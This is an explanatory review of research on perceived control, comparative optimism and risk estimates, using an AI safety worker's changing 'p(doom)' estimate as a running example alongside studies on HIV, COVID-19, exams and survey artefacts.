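# Perceived control, personal involvement and lower estimates of risk

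## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Perceived control is a person's belief that their own actions can change whether an event happens. People with more perceived control over a bad event tend to think it less likely to happen to them. Psychologists have mostly studied this with dangers that strike people one at a time, such as car accidents, crime and illness. They know much less about dangers that everybody shares, or about people who feel they have influence because they joined an effort to prevent one. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a good case for studying both, because people who work or campaign to make AI safe often say, as a percentage, how likely they think a catastrophe is.

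Suppose an engineer puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster at 20%. She joins an AI safety project, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm. A year later she says 10%. At least six things could explain the change:

- She learned something new about the danger, for instance that a safety method she had distrusted works fairly well.
- The danger itself shrank, thanks to her project or to somebody else's, or to a new law.
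- Working on the problem gave her a feeling of control, and the feeling lowered the number although nothing she had learned justified it.
- Having given up a year and perhaps a better salary, she felt the pull of commitment and drifted towards beliefs that made her choice look sensible.
- Her number became conditional on something else: at first she gave the risk if nobody does much about it, and later the risk given all the efforts she now sees around her.
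- If the two figures are a group's averages and not one woman's answers, perhaps nobody changed their mind, and the most frightened members simply left during the year.

The last of these is a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joins or leaves them rather than by membership itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) suggests that career selection may lower AI researchers' estimates of risk, presumably because people who see great danger in a technology are less keen to make a career of building it. In a safety project, we would expect the opposite at first, since worry is a reason to join. Commitment can also influence estimates in either direction. Someone who has spent a year fighting a danger has a motive to believe that the fight is going well, but also a motive to keep believing that the danger is large.

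New evidence and a real reduction in the danger are both good reasons to lower a risk estimate, and people easily confuse them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord separates them with an example from climate change. Humanity is emitting less carbon than it would have under business as usual, so its actions lowered the risk. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Extreme warming now seems less probable because scientists learned that the risk had been lower all along, not because anyone acted to reduce it.

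A rough test can distinguish these honest causes from a mere feeling of control. If the engineer has good evidence for a lower estimate, an outsider who saw the same evidence should lower theirs too. A feeling of control gives the outsider no such reason. The test is hard to apply because people tend to learn about a risk around the time they join the work on it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes agreeing to sit on the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute and deciding that it was time to think harder about the risk. He had been putting that off, partly because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He then read up on the subject, finishing one book within 24 hours. Anyone who compared his estimates before and after would have to work out how much of any change was due to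 the panel and how much to the reading.

### Control, involvement and optimism

In this report, "control" always means a person's influence over events, or their belief that they have it. In AI research, the word often means technical methods for restraining AI systems. A person's belief in their own influence may be correct. For example, a driver who fits winter tyres and slows down on ice has made a crash less likely.

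Psychologists call people's belief that they have more influence over an outcome than they do an "illusion of control". In *What is unrealistic optimism?*, Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017) give the example of gamblers who think they have a better chance of winning when they roll the dice themselves, and who bet more money when they do. The engineer would have this illusion if she thought her project changed the odds of catastrophe a good deal when it hardly changed them.

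Personal involvement means taking part in an activity that bears on an outcome, by choosing, acting, working or campaigning. Perceived control is a belief about one's influence, and a person can have either without the other. For example, a campaigner may march every month while convinced that it makes no difference. So the idea that joining a project lowers the engineer's estimate by making her feel in control depends on two claims, either of which could be false. The first is that joining makes her feel more influential, and the second is that feeling more influential lowers her estimate.

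Comparative optimism means rating one's own risk as lower than the average person's. Unrealistic optimism means doing so mistakenly, or underestimating one's own risk. Many psychologists use the terms interchangeably, but somebody who says that she is safer than average may well be right. Most people in a group can even say so without anyone being mistaken. Suppose one person in a group of ten has a 91% chance of some illness and the other nine have a 1% chance each. The average risk is 10%, so nine of the ten can truthfully say that theirs is lower. Statistical artefacts can also make unbiased answers look optimistic, as shown by earlier work cited in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017).

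Researchers measure comparative optimism in two ways, which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (2001), set out. The direct method uses a single question:

> Compared with the average person of your age and sex, how likely are you to have a serious car accident?

People typically answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), with "the same" in the middle. If the group's average falls below the middle, the group shows comparative optimism. The indirect method splits the question in two:

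> How likely are you to have a serious car accident? How likely is the average person of your age and sex to have one?

Each answer can be a percentage. The researcher subtracts the first answer, the personal estimate, from the second, the target estimate. A driver who says 4% for himself and 10% for the average driver gets a score of 6.

The choice of method affects what a study can show. Suppose a driving course makes this driver feel more in control and his score rises from 6 to 8. He may have lowered his estimate of his own risk to 2%, or he may have left it alone and raised his estimate for other drivers to 12%. Separate answers show which estimate changed, but the direct method does not. The direct method was the more common one for a long time, and Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd note that it also tends to produce more apparent optimism.

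### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

You can ask a person about their risk compared with another person's, their absolute risk, or the probability of an event that would happen to everyone. These are different quantities, and you may learn very little about the others from an answer about one.

Even with ordinary illnesses, people can be optimistic about their risk compared with others but pessimistic about their absolute risk. Jefferson and colleagues describe a woman who thinks she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer, yet overestimates her own chance of getting it, as measured by a risk calculator.

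The probability of a shared event is further away still. For many dangers, one can write a person's own risk as a product:

*my risk = (chance that the event happens) × (chance that it reaches me if it does)*

In a flu epidemic, washing my hands and staying at home lower the second factor and do next to nothing to the first. That is how caution can make one person safer than another. With human extinction the second factor is 1 for everybody. My risk, your risk and the average person's risk are then the same number, and the comparison between us is zero whatever that number is. (Catastrophe estimates often cover disasters short of extinction as well, and there someone with a remote farm might reasonably hope to do better than average.)

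A finding about comparative optimism therefore doesn't automatically apply to extinction. Part of the finding may come from people thinking worse of others' chances, but in a shared danger others' chances are the same as one's own. Part of it may come from precautions that really protect the person who takes them, but no such precautions exist when the second factor is 1. That leaves influence over the first factor, and one person among billions usually has very little. Perhaps we should therefore expect a weaker effect. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, summarising Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's review, reports that people show less comparative optimism about events outside their personal control, and the future of AI is outside most people's control.

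Still, someone who has joined a safety project may feel that she has some control over the first factor, and may lower her estimate of it for that reason. This would be understandable, but psychologists have usually measured a different quantity, so the claim that people do this needs its own evidence.

### What a catastrophe estimate is

A catastrophe estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes it as shorthand for a best guess, and reports the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, that anybody who gives such a number is just passing on a gut feeling. Hinton's own estimate is between 10% and 20%, a range that includes both of the engineer's answers. If he is right that these numbers are gut feelings, some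 of the change in her answer may be only one gut feeling replacing another.

The most widely used wording comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked how probable it is that AI progress will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median among the 1,321 researchers who answered was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, the range is 0% to 70%.

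Each part of that wording affects the estimate, including the outcome it names. The survey counts permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer decide their own future, but not everyone considers that "doom". In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a forum poll with only 21 answers on this point, about 80% left it out. Existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is broader still, since it includes futures where humanity survives but loses most of its potential. The forum post *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* concludes that one person can consistently hold a p(doom) of 20% and put existential catastrophe at 90% or more. An engineer who switched from the broad meaning to the narrow one could cut her estimate by half or much more without changing her mind about anything.

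Another part is the time limit, which the standard question lacks. For extinction within 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. That is only slightly lower than for the standard question, but a ten-year limit could greatly reduce the estimate of someone who expects trouble late in the century.

For the engineer, the assumption about everybody's efforts behind the number matters most. When Kestin and Soares put the standard question to the audience of a public talk, they added an instruction to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they think this may have pushed the answers up. Suppose the engineer believes that the risk is 20% without a serious response and close to zero with one, and that a serious response is as likely as not. With the same beliefs, she would answer 20% if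 told to make that assumption and about 10% otherwise. Before she joined, she may naturally have heard the question as "what happens if we carry on like this", but after a year among people who are trying to change course, she probably no longer does.

People's answers can also be inconsistent across different wordings of a question. In the 2022 round of the researcher survey, the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI progress in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The survey's organisers assign the wordings at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains for the 2023 round, so that a gap between two wordings does not reflect who chose to answer each one. Estimates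 someone made before and after joining a project are comparable only if the outcome, the time limit and the assumptions about everyone else stayed the same.

### Reading r and d

Two measures of effect size turn up constantly in this research, including in the meta-analyses, which pool many studies of control and risk.

The correlation r describes how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. If people with more perceived control give lower risk estimates, r is negative. An r of −0.3 is a respectable result in psychology, but it leaves many exceptions. If there were no relation, 50% of people in the upper half for perceived control would fall in the lower half for estimated risk. With an r of −0.3 and answers spread in the usual bell shape, about 60% do, and the other 40% still rate their risk in the upper half. An r of any size also doesn't show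 which of the two causes the other, or whether anyone is mistaken.

The measure d is the distance between two averages, in units of the ordinary spread of answers (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It can also measure how far one group's average is from a fixed point. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, which surveyed more than 8,600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports a d of 0.80 for comparative optimism about catching the virus, where the fixed point is "no difference between me and others". If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of that size would mean that roughly four in five people were on the optimistic side of that point.

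Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the 2023 survey, according to Kauk. If the average in a group that divided fell from 20% to 10%, the d would be about 0.43, which is less than a medium effect even though the group had halved its estimate. A d from a seven-point scale on which people compare themselves with others cannot be converted into percentage points of extinction risk.

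## Perceived control and estimates of one's own risk

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein published a survey in which 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. The list included good events, such as a large salary and a gifted child, and bad ones, such as a drinking problem and divorce. The students generally thought that the good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and the bad events less likely (Callisto, 2019, *The Relationship Between Optimism and Perceived Control of Life Events*).

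They were more optimistic about some events than others. Weinstein proposed four features of an event that might explain this: how bad it is, how common it is, how much people can control it, and whether people have a stereotype of the sort of person it happens to. Early research found strong evidence that people are more optimistic about controllable events and about rare ones. The evidence for the other two features was mixed.

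In 2001, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cited Peter Harris's 1996 review of the work on control, *Sufficient grounds for optimism?*, for the consistent finding that the more control people think they have over an event, the more comparative optimism they show about it. They suggest this happens because, when precautions can prevent an event, people tend to believe they are more likely than others to take them. For example, a woman who thinks she has a great deal of control over whether she catches HIV will probably see her own risk as fairly low.

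Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, then pooled 27 independent samples in a meta-analysis and confirmed the link. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001) quoted a correlation of .49, which they described as large, but it came from an earlier version with only 21 studies and may differ from the final result. The strength of the link depended on the participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they were at high risk of the event, and how the researchers had measured optimism. A correlation from one study may therefore be a poor guide to what another study would find.

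### Four ways to study control

Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd distinguish four ways of studying the link, which differ a good deal in what they can show.

Some researchers study perceived control by comparing different events. Quadrel, Fischhoff and Davis (1993), for instance, compared dangers that people can largely control, such as injury in a car accident or alcohol dependence, with sickness caused by air pollution or pesticides. But such dangers also differ in how severe and how common they are, and either difference might explain why people rate them differently. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd therefore left such comparisons out of their own analysis.

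In 1993 McKenna avoided part of the problem by keeping the event much the same. He asked people how likely they were to be in a car accident as a driver and as a passenger. They thought they were as likely as other passengers to have an accident, but considerably less likely than other drivers. If they simply believed they were lucky, they would presumably have rated their risk as passengers lower than other passengers' too.

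McKenna concluded that comparative optimism requires an illusion of control, which seems too strong. Callisto reports an objection by Budescu and Bruderman that people have direct access to their own intentions and actions but know much less about other people's. A careful driver knows that he means to slow down before the bend but doesn't know what the next driver means to do. As a passenger, he has no such knowledge of the driver's intentions, so this explanation predicts the same results as McKenna's illusion of control.

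Harris, Griffin and Murray (2008), in *Testing the limits of optimistic bias*, analysed ratings from 1,436 people in seven samples. They used a multilevel model, which separates the influence of the event from that of the person rating it. With frequency, severity and other features held constant, people still showed more comparative optimism about events they thought controllable. They also showed some comparative optimism about virtually every event, which is hard to reconcile with McKenna's conclusion unless they felt some control over all of them.

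Another approach is to compare people's answers about a single event. The researcher asks each participant how much control they have over catching HIV, for example, and how likely they are to catch it, and then correlates the answers. Because everyone rates the same danger, differences between dangers can't produce the correlation, though differences between people still can.

Some studies replace the question about the event with a personality scale, usually one for "locus of control", a person's general belief about whether what happens to them depends on their own actions or on luck and other people. Such a scale reveals little about how much control people think they have over a particular danger, since someone may feel in charge of life in general but helpless about cancer.

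Finally, researchers can give some participants more control than others, preferably at random, and see whether the groups' estimates differ. This is the most direct way to test whether control lowers estimates, but Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd wrote in 2001 that no published study had yet used it to study comparative optimism.

### Whose risk do people rate differently?

Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd wanted to find out whether perceived control goes with lower risk estimates for oneself or higher ones for others, so they needed studies that had collected and reported the two estimates separately. They found six that had collected them separately, but three had not reported the relevant results, and the reviewers could not reach the authors. The other three studies contained five samples, totaling 1,500 people.

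Four of the samples yielded correlations between perceived control and estimated risk. A negative correlation means that people with more perceived control gave lower estimates.

| Sample | Danger | Own risk | Other person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 heterosexual people at low risk | HIV | −.14 | −.10 (not significant) |
| 147 gay men at high risk | HIV | −.28 | −.29 |
| 493 heterosexual people at high risk | HIV | −.24 | −.10 |
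| 84 Dutch school students aged 15–18 | Five dangers, including cancer and a drinking problem | −.33 | .05 (not significant) |

The fifth sample was 535 visitors to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. Those who felt less control rated their own risk of HIV at 3.95 on average, and those who felt more control rated it at 3.43. The two groups' ratings of the other person's risk, 3.85 and 3.68, did not differ significantly.

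In every sample, people with more perceived control thought themselves less at risk. Their estimates for others were less consistently related to control, so Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd conclude that control mainly affects the personal estimate. This is a fair summary except for the gay men, among whom those with more perceived control gave lower estimates about equally for themselves and for other people. They seem to have thought that anyone could avoid HIV, which would make them less worried without making them feel much safer than others.

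Most of the evidence concerns HIV, but Harris, Griffin and Murray asked participants about a range of events. They also found that perceived control was more closely related to people's estimates of their own risk than to their estimates of the average person's.

The correlations are modest, and even the strongest, −.33, leaves many exceptions. They are more relevant than any correlation with comparative optimism to an engineer who estimates a single probability without comparing herself with anyone. However, they concern dangers that affect people one at a time.

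This conclusion can be true even if people see themselves as safer than others mainly because they overestimate other people's risk, as a review cited in *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* (Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) found. Suppose that everyone's real risk is 10%, and that everyone puts the average person's at 20%. Half of them perceive little control and put their own risk at 14%, while the other half perceive a lot and put theirs at 8%. The personal estimates average 11%, close to the real 10%, so the gap between self and others comes almost entirely from overestimating other people's risk. But only the personal estimates vary with perceived control.

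Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found a similar pattern among people who had recently been through a bad event, which may weaken the feeling of control. Burger and Palmer (1992) questioned students at a Californian university near the epicentre of an earthquake, one group three days later and another three months later. The first group thought they were as likely as anyone else to be seriously hurt in a natural disaster, while the second thought they were less likely. The groups differed in their estimates of their own risk but not in their estimates of the average person's risk. The second group may have regained a sense of control by then, but no one measured it, and the earthquake may simply have been easier to picture after three days.

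### An experiment with exams

Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009), in *Biases in social comparisons*, ran experiments of the kind that had been missing, though they asked about good grades instead of dangers. In one, 74 undergraduates named an important course they planned to take the following semester and imagined two versions of its final exam. In the high-control version, the exam covered only lecture material, and students received a list of the topics in advance. In the low-control version, they had to apply the course material to the real world and received no list. For each version, every student rated from 1 to 7 how likely they and the average undergraduate were to get a good grade.

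Students rated their own chances at 4.57 in the low-control version and 6.15 in the high-control version. They rated the average undergraduate's chances at 5.07 and 5.36. The difference between versions was about five times as large for their own chances as for the average undergraduate's. Students rated their own chances as worse than average in the low-control version and better than average in the high-control version.

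The low-control version produced pessimism, though one might have expected people without control to see themselves as average. Menon and colleagues found similar pessimism when they asked other students about a $200 raffle. These students rated their own chance of winning at 2.03 and the average student's at 2.81, although nothing in the question gave anyone else an advantage.

In a further experiment, 92 students each imagined only one version of the exam, after writing down two ways in which they either resembled or differed from the average undergraduate. Those who listed differences showed much the same pattern as before. They rated their own chances at 4.75 with low control and 6.39 with high control, and the average student's at 5.42 and 5.65. But among those who listed similarities, estimates for the average student differed more between low and high control (5.19 and 6.08) than estimates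 for oneself (5.43 and 5.92). The tendency for control to affect mainly one's own estimate may therefore depend on thinking of oneself as different from others.

The high-control exam was also easier to prepare for. A student who knows the topics in advance has good reason to expect a better grade, and an outsider who knew about the list would expect it too. The experiments therefore show that people raise their estimates when they imagine a situation that gives them more control, but not that the feeling of control alone would raise them. Menon and colleagues tested whether students' ratings of their own control explained the pattern of optimism and pessimism. Adjusting for those ratings weakened the pattern, but the test of this explanation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

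### Catching COVID-19 and falling seriously ill

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists compare two risks from the same disease that differed in how much people could control them. In the spring of 2020, people could do quite a lot to avoid catching the virus, but very little to ensure a mild illness if they caught it.

The survey of Dutch-speaking adults in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* measured perceived control directly. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated a person's control over infection at 3.32 and over the severity of the illness at 1.48. They were also more optimistic about infection than about severity, averaging 0.58 and 0.26 on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means "the same as the average person". Participants who thought infection more controllable were more optimistic about it (r = .21), and the same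 relation was weaker for severity (r = .11).

People who saw more control over infection were no more optimistic about severity (r = −.01). This counts against the idea that some people answer every question cheerfully, although people who saw more control over severity were somewhat more optimistic about infection (r = .16).

The control question asked how far infection was in "an individual's" own hands, which presumably includes everyone's. Believing that anybody can avoid the virus is not in itself a reason to feel safer than average. People must also believe that they use this control better than others do. On average, the participants did say that they followed the social distancing rules better than others of their age and sex, and those who rated their own compliance more favourably were also more optimistic about infection (r = .20). This fits Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's suggestion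 about precautions quite well.

Kuper-Smith, Doppelhofer and colleagues (2021), in *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, questioned the same 432 people in Britain, the United States and Germany three times between March and May 2020. Participants estimated risks, as percentages, for themselves and separately for a similar person. Their optimism about themselves was greatest for the risk of infecting others if they caught the virus, smaller for the risk of catching it, and absent for the risk of developing severe symptoms. We would expect this order if control mattered, since people who know they are infected can be almost sure of infecting no one if they stay away from others. But Kuper-Smith and colleagues inferred how much control people felt rather than asking them.

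A comparative score may also reveal little about an absolute estimate. In their study, participants put their own chance of catching the virus at 49% on average in March and 35% in May, while their comparative optimism, or how much safer they felt than other people, hardly changed.

Control cannot explain all the findings of the pandemic studies. In *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID‐19*, participants compared their chances of several bad outcomes after infection with those of the average person of their age and gender. On the same scale from −2 to +2, they averaged 0.12 for needing hospital treatment, 0.33 for needing intensive care and 0.43 for needing a ventilator there. Patients probably have no more control over needing a ventilator than over needing hospital treatment. But ventilation is rarer, and Harris and colleagues found in 2008 that people show more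 comparative optimism about events they consider rare.

### Choosing a danger and controlling its outcome

Control includes both choice about whether to face a danger and control over the outcome, but all these studies treat the two as one thing. A bungee jumper chooses freely to jump but can then do practically nothing about what happens. Someone who has to drive to work has little choice about being on the road but a good deal of control over the car.

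Controlling an outcome and choosing to face a danger might affect perceived risk in opposite directions. People who can control the outcome have a reason to expect less harm. Choosing to face the danger gives them no such reason and could make the danger seem greater, because a bad outcome is harder to bear when you brought it on yourself, and people may imagine that regret in advance.

If so, a question that mixes the two will make the link between control over the outcome and lower estimates of risk look weaker than it is. The HIV studies may well have this problem, because "control over becoming infected" could cover both deciding to sleep with someone and deciding to use a condom.

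The distinction also applies to the engineer who joins an AI safety project. She chose the work, but she didn't choose to live in a world where companies build advanced AI, and she would face the danger whether she joined or not. So her choice gives her little reason to expect that kind of regret. If joining changes her estimate through control, it must be because she believes she can influence the outcome. An engineer who takes a job building the most advanced systems may have more reason to expect regret, since she might later blame herself for contributing to the danger.

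### What the correlations can show about cause

The obvious explanation for a correlation between perceived control and low estimates of risk is that feeling in control makes people feel safe, but the low estimate could also come first. A driver who has gone twenty years without an accident may conclude that he is unlikely to have one, and then explain this by deciding that he has the car well under control.

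A third factor might also produce both the sense of control and the low estimate of risk. Careful people may really have more control and less risk, so neither belief need be mistaken. Mood might also affect both. In an experiment by Abele and Hermer (1993), which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reanalysed, students in a sad mood put their own risk of various bad events at 33% on average, compared with 23% for students in a neutral mood. If gloomy people also feel less in control, mood alone could produce a correlation between perceived control and estimated risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd say that the studies of control had not tested this.

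Comparing each person with themselves at different moments rules out explanations based on lasting differences between people. In *Gloomy and out of control?*, Wieczorek, Bleckmann and colleagues (2022) sent short questionnaires to 242 German adolescents up to five times a day for a week. At moments when the adolescents felt more in control of their lives, they also felt more optimistic, with a correlation of .50. A generally cheerful personality can't explain this, but a temporary good mood could. The questionnaire also asked how optimistic they felt, not how likely they thought a particular event was.

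Researchers sometimes use statistical adjustment to argue that perceived control links two other variables. For example, according to a summary of Helweg-Larsen's research from Dickinson College, male students were more confident than female students that they would avoid divorce, and perceived control partly accounted for the difference. But this kind of analysis assumes that the feeling of control comes before the confidence. The results would be the same if confident people inferred that they were in control.

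Together, the studies provide stronger evidence than any one of them alone. People with more perceived control give lower estimates of their own risk in studies with quite different weaknesses, and the relation remains when researchers account for how common and how severe the events are. Control probably plays some part, but it is unclear how much of the relation comes from the feeling of control itself and how much from real differences in what people can do.

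To separate these, an experiment has to change the feeling of control while leaving the real chances alone, for instance by letting some people pick their own lottery ticket. This is difficult outside the laboratory because people who feel in control may act on the feeling. In Menon and colleagues' final experiment, high-control students who had listed differences were more optimistic about their grade than those who had listed similarities, but they also planned to study more (6.1 hours a week, compared with 5.4). If they kept to their plans, some of their optimism would have been justified.

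Most of these correlations also compare different people at one time, whereas the question about the engineer concerns one person before and after a change. People who feel a lot of control may have had both that feeling and a low estimate of their risk since adolescence. Someone who first gains the feeling at 35, by joining a project, may not lower her estimate by the same amount.

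## Whether the link with control is an error

People who feel in control give lower estimates of their own risk, and they may be right to. Psychologists who call such people unrealistically optimistic have usually relied on a group's average. They argue that if everyone compares their own risk with the average person's, the answers should average zero, so a negative average means that the group as a whole is too optimistic.

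Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that this inference fails because unbiased people can also produce an average below zero. (This is Adam Harris, not the Peter Harris who reviewed the research on control.) They concluded that, if the bias exists at all, psychologists know considerably less than they had assumed about how large it is, what causes it and what strengthens it. Perceived control is one factor that supposedly strengthens it.

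### How accurate people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn accept that individual risks must average out to the population's average risk. Hahn and Harris (2014) explain this with the example of a disease that partly runs in families. Suppose it strikes 10% of people, and a fifth of the population has a family history of it. If those people have a 30% risk, everyone else must have a 5% risk, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If people know their family history and use it correctly, their estimates of their own risk will differ but still average 10%.

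Things go wrong when researchers collect such beliefs with a questionnaire. The usual scale runs only from −3 to +3, which causes a problem called scale attenuation. In their 2017 paper, Harris and colleagues illustrate it with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get, and with imaginary people who know their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3, for a much greater chance than average. The other 94% have no risk at all, but cautiously circle −1. The group's average is:

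*0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76*

A researcher would call this group optimistic, although every member knows the truth. The answers would balance only if the future patients answered almost +16. The length of the scale also affects real people's answers. Otten and van der Pligt (1996) found more comparative optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

A longer scale would not solve minority undersampling. A study of 100 people should include six future lung cancer patients on average, but the actual number varies by chance. About 44% of such samples contain fewer than six, while 39% contain more. With five patients, the average in the example falls to −0.80. A small study is therefore somewhat more likely to err towards apparent optimism than apparent pessimism. Over many studies, the errors should cancel out, at least when the scale is long enough, because samples with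 too many patients are less common but tend to miss by more.

Base-rate regression is harder to notice. People don't know exactly how common an event is in the population (its base rate). When an event is rare, they have more room to guess too high than too low, since nobody can guess below zero, so on average they overestimate how common it is. They can then look optimistic even if they reason perfectly from that overestimate.

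In a hypothetical example, a disease strikes 10% of people, and a warning sign is present in 80% of future patients and 20% of everybody else. People know how reliable the sign is, but they think the disease strikes 20%. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, those with the sign should put their own risk at 50%, and those without it at about 6%. The share of people who have the sign depends on the real base rate rather than the believed one, so it is 26%. The personal estimates therefore average 0.26 × 50% + 0.74 × 6%, or about 17%. This looks optimistic next to the 20% these people assign to the average person, but they are too pessimistic about both themselves and others, because the real risk averages 10%. Unlike a scale that is too short, this effect also distorts studies that ask for the two estimates separately.

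### Why control should enlarge the pattern

These artefacts can arise only if people know something that sets them apart from the average. If nobody has any clue whether they will get a disease, everyone should answer zero. When people can control an event, their own behaviour gives them a clue.

A woman who doesn't smoke and puts her risk of lung cancer below average is right, other things being equal, because the average includes smokers. Suppose that a fifth of people smoke and have a 22% risk, while the rest have a 2% risk, so the average is again 6%. Smokers are 16 percentage points above the average and non-smokers are 4 below it. If non-smokers answer −1, smokers would have to answer +4 to balance them, but the highest possible answer is +3, so the group's average answer is −0.2. For a disease that strikes 6% of people at random, with no warning and no means of prevention, the average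 answer would be zero. A psychologist who compared the two diseases would find more comparative optimism about the controllable one, even though nobody is biased about either.

### Looking for optimism that the artefacts can't explain

In 2017, Harris and colleagues reported five studies that looked for genuine optimism beyond these artefacts. In the first, 102 female students at Cardiff University compared their chances of experiencing 40 events with those of the average female student in their year, on a scale from −5 to +5. Most of the events came from Weinstein's 1980 survey, but Harris and colleagues changed some to include more good events that are rare. The students also rated how desirable and how controllable each event was, and guessed how many in 100 of their peers would experience it.

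Rare good events make a useful test because wishful thinking and the artefacts should have opposite effects. Wishful thinking should make students rate themselves more likely than others to marry a millionaire. The artefacts push the group's average towards "less likely than others", because most people will not marry a millionaire and some of them have reason to know it.

On average, the students rated their chances below other students' for the bad events (−0.32) and also for the good ones (−0.46). Their answers about starting salaries show the pattern clearly:

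| Starting salary | Guessed share of peers who will get it | Own chance compared with the average student's |
|---|---|---|
| Over £20,000 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Over £30,000 | 26% | −0.84 |
| Over £40,000 | 13% | −1.38 |

Presumably the students wanted the largest salary most, but it was the one they felt least likely to get compared with others.

How common an event seemed explained 58.4% of the variation in average answers between events. Controllability explained another 6%. Desirability explained none on its own, but its interaction with controllability explained a further 4%. The interaction arose because the more controllable a bad event seemed, the lower the students put their own chances compared with others', while control made little difference for good events.

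This is good evidence against general wishful thinking, at least among these students, but weaker evidence about control. The calculation uses only 40 events. Harris and colleagues expected the interaction because people use control to avoid bad events and bring about good ones. But the same result might well have appeared if the students had exaggerated their power to avoid controllable bad events.

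In the other four studies, Harris and colleagues gave everyone the same information about a risk, then asked some people about themselves and others about someone else. In one, students looked at a grid of black and white squares representing hospital beds and estimated the chance that they, or a student called Sarah, would end up in a bed contaminated with a deadly virus. In another, 389 Americans judged an imaginary dice game for $100 and the risk that a container of poison would fall on a city's water supply.

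The last two studies used real money and a bag of six coloured counters. Some participants received £5, which they would lose if they drew the red counter at least once in four draws, returning each counter to the bag before drawing again. Others judged the same game for another player.

People did not give significantly lower estimates for themselves in any of the four studies. In each study, the data were roughly six to eleven times more likely if there was no optimism than if there was some. In two of them, people rated bad outcomes as more probable than neutral ones. In the first counter study, for example, estimates of drawing red averaged 46% when money was at stake and 37% when it wasn't. The real chance was 52%, so estimates were more accurate when people had something to lose. In the second, people who might lose their own £5 gave higher estimates than people who judged another player's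 loss.

Nobody had any real control in these studies, because the outcomes depended on chance. The participants who judged their own game expected to draw the counters themselves, and similar involvement seems to make gamblers overrate their chances when they roll the dice. But these participants' estimates were no lower than those of people who imagined somebody else drawing. Harris and colleagues didn't ask how much control anyone felt, so this is only weak evidence that involvement alone may have little effect on the estimates.

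### Forgetting that other people take precautions

People might also make a mistake that has nothing to do with what they wish for. Chambers, Windschitl and Suls (2003), in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism*, proposed that when people compare their chances with those of others, they think mainly about their own, which the paper calls egocentrism. For example, someone who wonders whether she is more likely than others to be falsely accused of a serious crime may answer "less likely" because it will almost certainly never happen to her, forgetting that the same is true of other people. If the danger is controllable, she may think of her own precautions and forget that other people take them too.

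Chambers and colleagues tested this by asking 52 students about events within a short or a long period, such as buying their dream home within 6 years or within 32. More time raises everybody's chances, so it should make little difference to comparisons between people. But on a scale from −4 to +4, the students averaged −0.64 for short periods and 0.66 for long ones, and the difference appeared for both good and bad events. Unlike the Cardiff students, they also gave higher answers for good events than for bad ones, so wishful thinking may have played a part.

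In a later study, 63 students rated 64 events, both by comparing themselves directly with the average student and by giving separate estimates for themselves and the average student. A result caused by egocentrism should appear in the direct comparisons but not in the separate estimates, because a separate question about the average student makes people think about that student. An event's frequency affected only the direct comparisons, but the students were also optimistic about controllable events in their separate estimates. Chambers and colleagues therefore doubted that control works through egocentrism, and suggested that people may believe they have control that others lack.

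That suggestion is plausible, but base-rate regression could produce the same result. In the warning sign example, the two estimates differed only because people had a sign to base them on. Without it, everyone would have put both their own risk and the average person's at 20%. People's habits are also such signs, and they matter more when an event is controllable.

Harris and colleagues also dispute the wider evidence for egocentrism. The artefacts depend on how common an event is, so they would also lead people to give higher answers for longer periods. Chambers and colleagues pointed out that direct comparisons follow people's estimates for themselves more closely than their estimates for others. Harris and colleagues show that this can happen even if people divide one estimate by the other and give both full weight.

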